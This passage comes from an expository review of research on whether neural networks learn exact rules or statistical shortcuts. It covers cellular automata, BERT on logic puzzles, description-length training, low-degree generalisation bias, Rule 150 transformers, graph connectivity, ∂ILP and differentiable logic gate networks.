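| 1 | 25 | 3 times the minimum | 85 |
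| 2 | 48 | 4 times | 453 |
| 3 | 71 | more than 24 times, the widest tried | unknown |

(The last column follows from the sizes of the layers.)

The successful small runs depended on lucky starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon flipped the sign of a single weight in one such start, training failed about 20% of the time. When they flipped one sign in a finished solution, about 90% of the networks could not be trained back to a correct one, even though 24 of their 25 weights were already right. They interpret the results through the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a wide network learns more reliably because it contains many small subnetworks, at least one of which is likely to start with good weights. Their findings are consistent with this hypothesis but do not rule out other explanations.

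The training data also made a large difference. Minimal networks succeeded much more often at one proportion of live cells. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) used specially designed boards and found that even one could be enough for a minimal network to learn the rule. Training data mattered for addition as well. At first, about one in ten of Zarechnev's 75-parameter adders learned the task. After he raised the share of examples chosen for their carries from 30% to 80% and phased them out on a fixed schedule, all three of his 74-parameter runs succeeded. Three runs is a small sample, but the architecture had barely changed.

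Lehmann (2026) found a wider gap between hand-built and trained networks when the networks were more complicated. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished puzzle games and had them write the weights of networks that play the games. The models were not allowed to train, fit or search, so these networks count as hand-built, with a language model in place of the person. When GPT-6 Astra also designed the architecture, its networks succeeded in 89% of attempts at new levels. Lehmann then replaced the weights in Astra's designs with random ones and trained them for up to six hours per run, and the trained networks succeeded in 1% of attempts.

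The written weights help explain why. Across the four strongest language models, 93% of the weights in such networks were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Many of the networks were logic circuits, with AND as a product and NOT as 1 − min(max(0, x), 1). Like a threshold unit, that version of NOT has zero derivative for inputs below 0 or above 1. Many of the designs had no gradient when training began. Lehmann notes that another training method might still have worked.

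### Correct answers without the rule

The minimal networks in the Game of Life experiments had few ways to give correct answers without learning the rule, but larger networks have many. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022) studied this problem in BERT, an early transformer language model, using a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic.

In each puzzle, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from some given facts and rules. Suppose Alice is kind and calm, and the rules are "if kind and calm, then wise" and "if wise, then happy". The query "Alice is happy" is true and takes two steps to prove. A standard procedure, forward chaining, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until there is nothing new to add. If the query never appears among the facts, the answer is false.

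Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that it carries out this procedure. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer performs one round of reasoning. The resulting network solves every SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most ten steps, so BERT has enough capacity for the task.

They then trained BERT on puzzles of up to six steps, which they generated in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the second, they started by labelling each statement true or false at random and then picked facts and rules consistent with the labels. Either method can produce every puzzle in the set, and each supplied 560,000 examples, which they split into training, validation and test sets. These are the percentages of correct answers:

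| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

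A network that followed the rules of logic would do equally well in every row. Training on both kinds of puzzle gave nearly perfect results on both, but a small change to the second method brought accuracy on six-step puzzles back down to 55.2%, not much better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues blame statistical cues. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules more often have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, "true" was the more common answer whenever there were more than 40 rules. Because this cue comes from logic itself, it will turn up in almost any collection of puzzles. They balanced it out for puzzles with up to 80 rules, but they argue that there are countless other cues and that removing them all at once isn't feasible. The accuracy figures show that the trained BERT wasn't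 following the rule, but not which cues it used.

BERT is tiny by today's standards, and its exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Lehmann's more recent experiment, from 2026, also compared written and learned weights in the same architecture, a network with 57,289 parameters. Lehmann trained one group of networks to imitate an exact solver on the practice levels, where they succeeded in 92% of attempts. He then redrew the same levels with colours, shapes and layouts the networks hadn't trained on, but kept the rules the same. The networks' success rate fell to 13%, while that of Astra's written weights fell by about one percentage point.

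Astra's written networks solved 56% of new levels after feedback, while these learned networks solved 11%. But Lehmann points out that the two approaches also relied on different information. The language models read each game's source code, while the learned networks were trained only on 15 to 30 starting positions per game and variations of them. The code showed that a wall is still a wall in another colour, which the training examples may never have made clear.

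A further test suggests that the architecture had enough capacity to solve the levels. When Lehmann trained the same architecture on all levels in all ten drawing styles, it solved 90% of the levels he had previously held back, but only 26% after the colours were shuffled. In the first layer, 73% of the hand-written channels that read colour had weights that treated many colours alike, whereas every learned channel had a separate pattern for each of the 16 colours. Training with shuffled colours made the networks robust to a new appearance, but they then solved only 20% of the practice levels.

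### Whether training keeps an exact solution

Training can miss the hand-built solution either because it never finds it or because it moves away from it. A researcher can tell these apart by starting training from the hand-built weights. If another network scores better on the training objective, a better search method won't make training settle on the hand-built one.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan and colleagues, 2024) studies strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. After each symbol, the network gives probabilities for the next one. Lan and colleagues built an LSTM, a recurrent network with a separate memory, by hand. This "golden network" gives exactly the right probabilities for strings of any length. The best LSTM they trained first went wrong at 73 a's.

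Such a network is usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. With a finite sample, the exact network generally doesn't have the lowest cross-entropy. Suppose each a is equally likely to be followed by another a or by the first b. Among 100 training strings, 53 might have a b straight after the first a. A network that correctly gives b a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.6931 at that point, while one that incorrectly gives 0.53 has a lower loss of 0.6913.

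The problem is worse at the longest lengths in the training sample. If the longest training string has eight *a*'s, the loss is lowest when the network assigns zero probability to a ninth *a*, which makes it wrong about every longer string.

A description-length objective changes this by penalising complexity. It adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. In the example, changing 0.5 to 0.53 saves about 0.26 bits over the 100 strings, but writing 53/100 takes several more bits than writing 1/2, so the exact value gives the lower total. If 53% of 100,000 strings had a b in that place, the change would save about 260 bits, and the objective would correctly favour 0.53.

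*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) tested this by starting training from networks built by hand for several formal languages, including balanced brackets. Minimising description length was the only training objective that, in every experiment, kept the hand-built network or replaced it with one at least as good. The paper also suggests that when ordinary training produces a good network, this may be because gradient descent never fully minimises the cross-entropy, since a network that did so would overfit.

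These experiments start from a known solution, so they can't show that a search from random weights would reach it. That search is also difficult because description length changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

Lehmann's written networks stopped working for another reason, which was that their weights were fragile. He continued training some of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for completing levels, and their success rate on new levels fell from 50% to 1%. Most of the drop came before the first checkpoint, by which point the weights had moved by only about one part in 10,000. Random changes of the same size did about as much damage, so the direction of training was not the cause. Even random noise of one part in ten million cut success from 51% to 31%.

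When Lehmann asked three language models for sturdier weights, two wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. But the first training update to these networks was 10 to 100 times larger, and it still removed most of their success. This result comes mainly from three or four games, because the written networks hardly worked on the others he tried.

### Why gradient descent can miss a circuit

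Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, so it needs partial progress towards the rule to reduce the error. Some circuits offer that and others don't. Compare two rules on four random bits:

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

(x₁ XOR x₂) XOR (x₃ XOR x₄)

Suppose a network has learned only the first gate. This already helps it predict the output of the first rule, which is certainly 1 if x₁ AND x₂ is 1, and is 1 with probability 1/4 if x₁ AND x₂ is 0. For the second rule, the output is 1 half the time whatever x₁ XOR x₂ is, so learning the first gate alone doesn't improve the predictions, even though the circuit needs it.

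*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proves a theorem about tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate combines two values from the level below. If the output of every gate that affects the final answer is sufficiently correlated with that answer, a form of gradient descent learns the circuit efficiently. The paper argues that without such correlations, no gradient-based method can learn these circuits efficiently.

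Their experiment with parity shows the difference. The input had 128 bits, and the answer was the parity of five of them, which the network had to identify from 264,566,400 possible combinations. Its single layer of 128 hidden units was more than enough to represent the rule. Training failed completely when each bit had a 0.5 probability of being 1, but reached a perfect solution when that probability was 0.6.

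The reason is clearest if we write the two values of a bit as 1 and −1, so that the parity is the product of the five relevant bits (up to a choice of sign). If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, its average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Multiplying the answer by a relevant bit cancels that bit, since 1² and (−1)² are both 1, and leaves the product of the other four, whose average is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Multiplying by an irrelevant bit cancels nothing, so the average is 0.2⁶ = 0.000064, which is 25 times smaller. With evenly balanced bits, both averages are zero, so this comparison can't distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones.

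Both runs used the same rule and architecture. Only the mix of examples changed, as it did when Springer and Kenyon varied the share of live cells. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove that for every tree of AND, OR and NOT gates there is some distribution of examples from which their method recovers the circuit exactly. But their method has a large advantage, because it trains one layer at a time in a network that already has the circuit's tree shape, with a small group of units in place of each gate. Training only has to find what each gate does, whereas in an ordinary network it would also have to find the wiring.

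## Experiments that leave part of the rule out of the training data

The mix of training examples can determine whether a network learns a rule, even when every kind of input has some chance of appearing. Researchers can also leave one kind of input out of training entirely, then test the network on it. More than one rule then fits the training data, and the network's answers on the missing inputs show which one it learned.

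### A network that copies only even numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained networks to copy their input, which is about the simplest rule there is. The networks had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, with one input and one output for each bit of a binary number. A network trained on all 1,024 ten-bit numbers learned to copy them. Another, trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, failed on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference.

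The failure comes from the last output bit, whose target was 0 for every training number. Its error signal in backpropagation is therefore (0 − o) · o(1 − o), which is negative for every input, so each update pushes the last output towards 0. The other nine targets don't appear in this formula, so what those nine output units learn about copying doesn't carry over to the tenth.

The last input bit was 0 throughout training. Backpropagation multiplies each weight change by the sending unit's output, so the weights from this input kept their random starting values.

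The output units share a hidden layer, so training one can change the input to the others. Marcus (2003) accepts this in *Relations between Variables* but argues that it isn't enough, because each output unit still has to learn its own connections from the hidden units.

The rules "copy all ten bits" and "copy nine bits, then write 0" both fit all 512 even numbers. Marcus calls the network's choice of the second rule a reasonable induction, but his point was that people choose differently. When he informally tested adults on a five-bit version, they consistently copied the last bit too.

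Marcus trained a network to copy all the ten-bit numbers, including odd ones, and then trained it to reverse the bits of even numbers. It still couldn't reverse odd numbers. Reversal moves the last input bit to the front, and that bit is 0 in every even number, so the first output unit's target was always 0 in the second stage. He found a similar failure in a recurrent network with a separate unit for each word, which learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" but did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

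Marcus's argument applies to networks that train every connection separately, and some designs don't do that. A network with one input unit and one output unit, whose output is a weight times the input, copies every number once the weight reaches 1. It cannot learn to copy only some of them. If a network applied one small copying unit to all ten bits, as a network for Rule 150 can apply the same units to every cell, training on nine bits would be enough for it to copy the tenth.

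### The lowest-degree rule that fits

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) looks for a general pattern in how networks fill such gaps. Its inputs are 1 for false and −1 for true, so XOR is again a product of bits. Any rule on these bits can be written as a sum of products of bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁·x₂ has degree 2.

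Suppose the rule is x₁·x₂ but x₂ is always 1 in training, so x₁·x₂ and x₁ agree on every training example. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network tend to learn the lowest-degree function that fits, which here is x₁. When x₂ is −1, the right answer is −x₁, so a network that learns x₁ is wrong on every unseen input.

To compare two functions, Abbe and colleagues add up the squared coefficients at each degree and start from the highest. The function with the smaller total there counts as lower, and a tie goes to the next degree down. Their example is a majority vote among three voters, which has the formula

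(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

Suppose the first two voters never both vote −1 in training. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on every training example, and adding any multiple of it to the formula leaves the fit unchanged. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the degree-3 term and gives

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

When the first two voters both vote −1, the majority is −1 whatever the third voter does. The new formula gives 2x₃ − 1, which is 1 if the third voter votes 1 and −3 if not. The sign of the result therefore matches the third vote, when it should always be negative.

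The lowest-degree rule also matches Marcus's result. For the last output bit, "always write 0" is a constant, with degree 0, while copying the last input bit has degree 1. But the proofs don't cover his networks. Abbe and colleagues prove the tendency for three simplified kinds of model, two of them linear networks, and their evidence for transformers comes from experiments. They found that very large learning rates and some other architectures put more weight on high-degree terms. The tendency can fade when the rule depends on many bits, or when each position in a transformer can attend only to earlier ones.

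The same tendency would hurt length generalisation. A network with 40 inputs can take a 20-bit string as a 40-bit string whose last 20 bits never change. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree fit never uses an input that stayed fixed in training, because replacing that input with its fixed value would lower the degree without changing any training answer. For parity, the lowest-degree fit to the short strings computes the parity of the first 20 bits and ignores the rest, so it is right on only half of random 40-bit strings.

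### Rule 150 with one row missing

In these cases the training data held no evidence about the missing inputs. In the preprint *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) removed only the direct evidence. Small two-layer transformers learn to predict Rule 150 on a ring of 101 cells. Gray picked one row of the eight-row truth table and left every cell with that neighbourhood out of the training error at every time step. The network never received the correct value for any of those cells.

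Rule 150 makes this a hard test because flipping any one input bit flips the output. Suppose the missing row is 111, whose output should be 1:

| Bits that differ from 111 | Rows | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

A method that copies the answer of the most similar row, or the majority answer of the three most similar, outputs 0. If every row gets an equal vote, the wrong answer still wins four to three. If rows at distances 1, 2 and 3 instead have weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0, the correct answer's lead is 3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃, which is never above zero, so the correct answer can at best tie. Gray extends the proof to several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

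The lowest-degree function gets this row wrong as well. If 0 is written as 1 and 1 as −1, the rule is x₁x₂x₃. The expression (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) is 8 on row 111 and 0 on the other seven, and adding it to the rule cancels the degree-3 term. The resulting function fits all seven visible rows but gives 7 on row 111, where the correct value is −1.

The seven visible rows therefore give these methods no help with the eighth. The evidence comes from what happens one step later. Here is the start of a pattern in which 111 occurs once, with a question mark for the cell whose value the network never receives:

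```
start     0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 1    0 1 0 ? 0 1 0
step 2    1 1 0 1 0 1 1
```

The third cell in step 2 is 0, and its neighbourhood in step 1 was 1, 0 and an unknown cell. The visible rows include 100, which gives 1, and 101, which gives 0, so the unknown cell must be 1. Gray checked this on full rows with an exact equation solver. The solver could not determine any of the missing values from one time step. With two steps, it had about 31 equations for about 12.5 unknown cells and could determine all of them in every sample.

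### Three ways of training on several steps

Gradient descent has to be able to use the information in the data, and Gray compared three training regimes. In soft unrolling, the network predicts a probability for each cell and takes the whole row of probabilities as its next input, for four steps. A bad prediction for a missing cell causes an error in a visible cell one step later, and the gradient passes back through both steps to correct the prediction. Hard unrolling rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before feeding it back, and computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. In the third regime, the network predicts a single step, so the missing cells have no later effects.

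Gray made this comparison on a wider rule, Rule D, rather than Rule 150. In Rule D, a cell's next value depends on five cells, so the rule's table has 32 rows, and Gray hid eight of them. A run counts as a success if the network gets at least 70% of the missing cells right.

| Rule | Training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on missing cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, all eight rows in turn | Soft, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
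| Rule 150, the six rows that had failed | Soft, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Rule D | Soft | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Rule D | Hard | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Rule D | Single step | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

On Rule D, always guessing the more common output of the hidden rows gives 62.5%, so the single-step networks learned essentially nothing about those rows. Hard unrolling succeeded in 16 of 80 runs on another automaton, Rule 30, so soft unrolling isn't strictly necessary. Ten of those successes were on rows where a vote among the three nearest rows gives the wrong answer.

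The transformers succeeded most reliably on rules other than pure XOR, the only rule the impossibility proof covers. On pure XOR they usually failed at first, and all eight early successes involved just two of the eight rows. In the longer runs, they got four of the other six rows right all ten times, but 000 only three times and 111 four times. Still, a single success is enough to refute the claim that transformers can never do this, and two networks reached 100%.

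Gray says that some unsuccessful runs on Rule 150 settled on a different rule that was consistent with the visible cells. Two time steps determine the missing values when every cell is 0 or 1, as in the solver, but soft unrolling passes on probabilities. A network could predict 0.4 for a missing cell, which counts as 0, and learn to treat 0.4 as a 1 on the next step. It would then predict the visible cells correctly despite getting the missing row wrong.

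For Rule 150, accuracy on the missing cells stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%, and then rose sharply. Before that point, the network's other mistakes mask the errors that the missing row causes. Gray also argues that Rule D is easier because it leaves 24 rows visible, compared with 7 for Rule 150. Rule D's own results fit this, since every run succeeded with up to 14 hidden rows and none did with 16. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Rule 30 and Rule 106 also left seven rows visible, and 41 and 55 of their 80 runs, respectively, succeeded within 50 epochs. All ten runs of Rule G, another five-cell rule, succeeded with only eight of its 32 rows visible.

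### What Gray's result rules out

Gray presents the experiment as evidence against the view that transformers can only interpolate, that is, predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. The proof rules out similarity methods that see only the seven visible rows, but the transformer also saw the later time steps, so the two are not fully comparable. Gray did give random forests the starting row and the visible cells from all four steps, and they got less than 1% of the missing cells right with 500 trees and roughly 10% with 100. However, the forests predicted each cell directly from the starting row. They did not have to apply one rule repeatedly, which is how the transformer gets the indirect evidence.

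The result doesn't contradict Marcus's either. In his experiment, the last bit was never 1 in training, whereas in Gray's, every input bit and the output take both values and only one combination is missing. In 1998, Marcus argued that the kind of network he studied cannot extend a rule like copying to a bit value it has never trained on, but he left open how well it handles new combinations of familiar values.

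A second experiment by Gray also tests a new combination. The network is given numbers produced by two operations in sequence, such as XOR followed by OR, and has to identify the operations and apply them. The seven operations form 49 ordered pairs, and Gray left one pair at a time out of the training data. The transformers averaged 41.8% on the missing pair, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. Here too the training data contain nearly all the information needed, since a program that estimated each operation's truth table from the other pairs and then tried every combination scored at least 99% on the seven pairs Gray reports in detail. When the network had to name the operations without writing out the intermediate results, its accuracy fell by about 40% to 80% on the four pairs Gray tested this way.

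### What a fitted polynomial can show

Gray says circuit extraction confirms that the successful networks compute XOR exactly. The main evidence is that, for the two networks with perfect accuracy on the missing cells, a fitted polynomial in the left, centre and right cells has large coefficients on the terms that multiply cells together.

A polynomial of this kind fits any rule on three bits. It has eight coefficients (a constant, three single cells, three pairs and one triple), and a three-bit truth table has eight rows, so there is always exactly one perfect fit. For XOR with inputs of 0 and 1, it is

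L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

Anything that computes three-way XOR gives this formula, up to the scale of its outputs. Network B with a third input and network A with its extra hidden unit both give it, although they reach their answers by different steps. So the fit shows which function the network computes, but not how it computes it. A perfect fit across many different rows would add to the accuracy figures by showing that the transformer's output depends on only three of the 101 cells it takes in.

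Gray acknowledges that the claim is about the function and that other circuits could implement it. In the preprint, a simple classifier that read the networks' internal values identified the XOR 57% of the time after the first layer and 98% after the second, so the answer mostly forms in the second layer. Removing either layer ruined the predictions, but removing half of a two-layer network would do that for almost any method the network used.

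Gray also proves that one transformer layer can compute any three-cell rule. Two attention heads fetch the neighbouring cells, and eight hidden units each detect one row of the truth table. This is the old row-by-row construction, and it doesn't show what the trained transformers learned.

### When leaving cases out helps

Withholding examples can help a network learn a rule. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a task where it led the network to learn an algorithm instead of a shortcut. The network receives a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and has to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them.

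Ye and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The transformers got nearly every new random graph completely right. They got almost no graphs completely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate groups in which every node is joined to every other node in its group.

One way to solve the problem is to multiply matrices. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and wherever a node is paired with itself. The entries of A² are positive for nodes at most two steps apart, those of A³ for nodes at most three, and so on. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together. Each layer therefore triples the distance the network can cover, so L layers cover 3ᴸ steps.

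With suitable weights, an L-layer network provably gives the right answer on every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. There is also a proof that no choice of non-negative weights works on all graphs with distances of 3ᴸ + 1, provided the graphs have enough nodes. Trained networks matched this limit closely, even though their weights were allowed to be negative. Two-layer networks were reliable up to 9 steps and three-layer networks up to 27. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

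A two-layer network can connect nodes up to 9 steps apart. The longest path in a ten-node chain is 9 steps, so the network has enough capacity for the graphs on which the first transformers failed. They failed because their training data included random graphs with connected nodes more than 9 steps apart. Matrix multiplication can't connect these nodes within two layers, but the network can still reduce its error by predicting that nodes with many edges are connected. This works fairly well on random graphs but fails on two separate groups of ten fully joined nodes, because every node has nine edges but no path runs between the groups.

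Ye and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the weights split into a part that multiplies matrices and a shortcut that uses the number of edges. Connected nodes beyond the network's reach strengthen the shortcut, while unconnected nodes weaken it when it wrongly predicts that they are connected. When they trained a one-layer network only on graphs within its reach, the matrix part made up nearly all of the weights. The same restriction enabled an ordinary two-layer transformer to solve the two-chain graphs. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

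Zhang and colleagues had concluded that removing every misleading cue from their logic puzzles wasn't feasible. Ye and colleagues removed the examples that the network could get right only by using the cue, so they didn't need to balance it out. This requires knowing the network's limit and the difficulty of each example, which is easy to calculate for paths in a graph but may not be for other tasks.

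### Longer inputs than in training

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, by Delétang and colleagues, is a well-known study of length generalisation. Gray cites it as one of two 2022 studies that found transformers fail on sequences longer than those in training. Gray attributes the failure to specific features, such as the way transformers encode positions, but says many people take it as evidence that transformers are fundamentally unable to learn algorithms. Others have tried to predict which algorithms will carry over to longer inputs by writing them as programs in RASP, a language modelled on transformer operations. Gray's own experiment doesn't settle why transformers fail on longer sequences, because its rows always had 101 cells.

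Ye and colleagues ran a more recent test on a very small scale. They trained one-layer networks, which can handle distances of up to 3, on graphs with eight nodes. Networks trained on distances of up to 2 solved short chains but failed on slightly longer ones, although weights that solve both exist. Networks trained on distances of up to 3 did best across both lengths, while those trained on distances of up to 4 struggled with both.

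This result agrees with the 2022 finding that transformers fail on longer inputs, but it shows that the failure need not come from a lack of capacity. Including the longer distances in training fixed the failure, but that is not length generalisation. The two-layer transformer's success on ten-node chains was not length generalisation either. It had learned to handle an unfamiliar shape of graph, but its training limit already allowed paths of 9 steps.

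## Networks built so that their logic can be read directly

Gray's fitted polynomials showed which rule the successful transformers computed but not how they computed it. A designer can avoid this problem by restricting the network in advance so that whatever it learns is already a list of rules or gates that a person can name. Such networks are difficult to train because gradient descent makes small adjustments, and a gate cannot change gradually from AND to OR. Most designs therefore blend many candidate rules or gates during training and select one at the end, which can change what the network computes.

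### Weights that choose between rules

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) describes ∂ILP (differentiable inductive logic programming), a system that produces a logic program, which is a list of if-then rules. The user supplies background facts, positive examples where the relation to be learned holds, and negative examples where it doesn't. The system looks for rules that derive the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

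One of their worked examples has four items in a row: a, b, c and d. The facts state which item is next to which, and the system has to learn when one item comes before another. This program is correct:

```
before(X, Y)  if  next(X, Y)
before(X, Y)  if  next(X, Z) and before(Z, Y)
```

Before training, ∂ILP generates every rule that fits a template. The template sets how many extra variables (such as Z) a rule may have and whether its conditions may use relations that are still being learned. In this example, the first template produces 8 candidate rules and the second produces 58. Taking one rule from each gives 464 possible definitions of "before". Each pair has a weight W, and training changes only these weights. A softmax converts them into probabilities by dividing each e^W by the sum of all 464 exponentials.

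∂ILP gives every possible fact, such as "a comes before c", a value between 0 and 1. The supplied facts start at 1 and the rest at 0. To apply a rule, ∂ILP multiplies the values of its two conditions and takes the highest product across the possible choices of Z. For each pair of rules, it keeps the higher of the two results, then averages these results over all pairs, weighting each pair by its probability. It then combines the new value y with the old value x as x + y − xy, and repeats the process for a set number of steps.

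Suppose the correct pair has a probability of 0.6 and the other pairs contribute nothing:

| After step | a before b | a before c | a before d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

All three statements are true, so their targets are 1. Increasing the weight of the correct pair raises all three final values, so gradient descent can reduce the error by increasing that weight. If the pair's probability reaches 1, three steps are enough to make every value exactly 1.

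Evans and Grefenstette extract a program by keeping every rule with a probability above 0.1. On tasks without errors in the data, all the probability ends up on a single choice unless training gets stuck, so the program matches the network. If the probability stays spread out, the two can differ. For example, if two pairs of rules each have a probability of 0.5, the network gives only half confidence to conclusions that follow from just one pair, while a program containing both pairs treats all of those conclusions as true.

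The blending also makes the system tolerate mistakes in its examples, which traditional rule-learning programs can't do. With 5% of the examples mislabelled, ∂ILP's mean squared test error was zero to three decimal places on all six tasks in this experiment. With 20% mislabelled, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

### Learning that 4 is less than 6

∂ILP can also learn from images. In one task it receives two pictures of handwritten digits and must decide whether the left digit is less than the right. A separate network, trained beforehand, turns each picture into a probability for each digit, and ∂ILP uses these probabilities as the starting values of its facts.

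In *Learning explanatory rules from noisy data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2018) removed some pairs of digits from training, along with every picture of those pairs. For example, their system, ∂ILP, might see that 4 < 5 and 5 < 6 but never see 4 compared with 6. ∂ILP still had a low test error when it had seen only 40% of the pairs. The error of an ordinary network rose above 0.40 as the share of unseen pairs grew to 90%.

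One of the learned programs shows why ∂ILP can handle the missing pair. With its invented relations renamed p and q, it is:

```
answer    if  right image is X  and  p(X)
p(X)      if  left image is Y   and  q(Y, X)
q(X, Y)   if  next(X, Y)
q(X, Y)   if  q(X, Z)  and  q(Z, Y)
```

The relation q is "less than". Since 5 directly follows 4 and 6 directly follows 5, the last rule gives q(4, 6). Evans and Grefenstette describe ∂ILP as "doomed to generalise" because its rules contain only variables, not particular numbers. The program could therefore hardly have treated 4 and 6 as an exception.

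The ordinary network had a harder task because it received only the 20 numbers that the image classifier produced for the two pictures, while ∂ILP was also given facts about which digit follows which. The experiment therefore can't show how much of ∂ILP's advantage came from the form of its rules and how much from those extra facts.

Evans and Grefenstette compared ∂ILP with Metagol, a rule-learning program that contains no neural network. On 20 standard tasks without images, ∂ILP solved all 20, while Metagol found a correct program for 17 and ran out of time on the other three. Metagol found general rules in those 17 cases without gradient descent, so they can't be due to it.

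∂ILP's programs are always explicit, but they can be odd. Another solution to the digit task keeps the first line of the program above and replaces the rest:

```
p(X)      if  next(Y, X)  and  q(X, Y)
q(X, Y)   if  next(Y, X)  and  left image is Y
q(X, Y)   if  next(Y, X)  and  q(Y, Z)
```

If the left image is a 4, this program derives q(5, 4), q(6, 5), q(7, 6) and so on. It answers "yes" if the right digit is the larger number in one of these pairs. The program is correct, but q no longer means "less than", and it takes some work to see that the program as a whole computes "less than".

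### What the rules make possible, and what they cost

In another task, ∂ILP learned from the numbers 0 to 6 which numbers are divisible by 3. The resulting program accepts 0 and any number that is 3 more than one it already accepts. Evans and Grefenstette tested it on 7, 8 and 9, but a reader can see that it is right for every whole number. Unlike the extracted program, the network runs for a fixed number of steps, so it can only accept numbers it can derive in that many steps.

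Only 10% of 200 training runs on this task succeeded. For divisibility by 5, the rate was 14% according to the paper's results table and 30% according to its text, even though ∂ILP had the relations "2 more" and "3 more" to build on. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system perhaps 100 times and keeping the program with the lowest training error. With a 10% success rate, all 100 runs would fail about once in 38,000 attempts.

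The templates are a more serious drawback, because someone has to decide how many rules and invented relations the answer needs before knowing what it is. Evans and Grefenstette call this the main weakness of rule-learning systems, including theirs. They also tried searching through possible templates automatically, which required a large cluster of computers.

Memory is the other limit. With |C| items and |P| relations, there are up to n = |P| · |C|² + 1 possible facts, and one part of the calculation stores

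3 · n · |C| · (number of rule pairs)

numbers. For the four items in a row, this is 3 × 33 × 4 × 464, or about 184,000. With 100 items in the row it would be about 2.8 billion, for the same two-line program. A cheaper version with one weight per rule would need only 8 + 58 = 66 weights here, but Evans and Grefenstette found that it got stuck on harder tasks. They restricted ∂ILP to relations between at most two things and didn't test it on the large datasets common in their field.

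### Blending logic gates

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2022) describes a network that blends logic gates in the same way that ∂ILP blends rules. Each node has two inputs, a and b, and a weight for each of the 16 possible two-input gates. During training, the node outputs a weighted average of all 16, using versions of the gates that accept any value between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the highest weight, and the result is an ordinary logic circuit.

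This final step, discretisation, can change the answers. Suppose a node has settled on 40% AND, 30% XOR and 30% "copy the first input":

| Inputs | Blended output | Rounded | AND alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blend as a whole copies its first input, but AND has the largest weight, so the finished circuit uses AND and gets the second row wrong.

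Choosing the gate that best matches each node's rounded outputs would fix this example but not the general problem. In the blended network, the next node receives 0.6 rather than 1. If that node is a pure AND gate and both its inputs are 0.6, it outputs 0.36, which rounds to 0, but it would output 1 if its inputs were rounded first. Later nodes may have learned to use such in-between values, as some of Gray's transformers may have done with their unrounded predictions.

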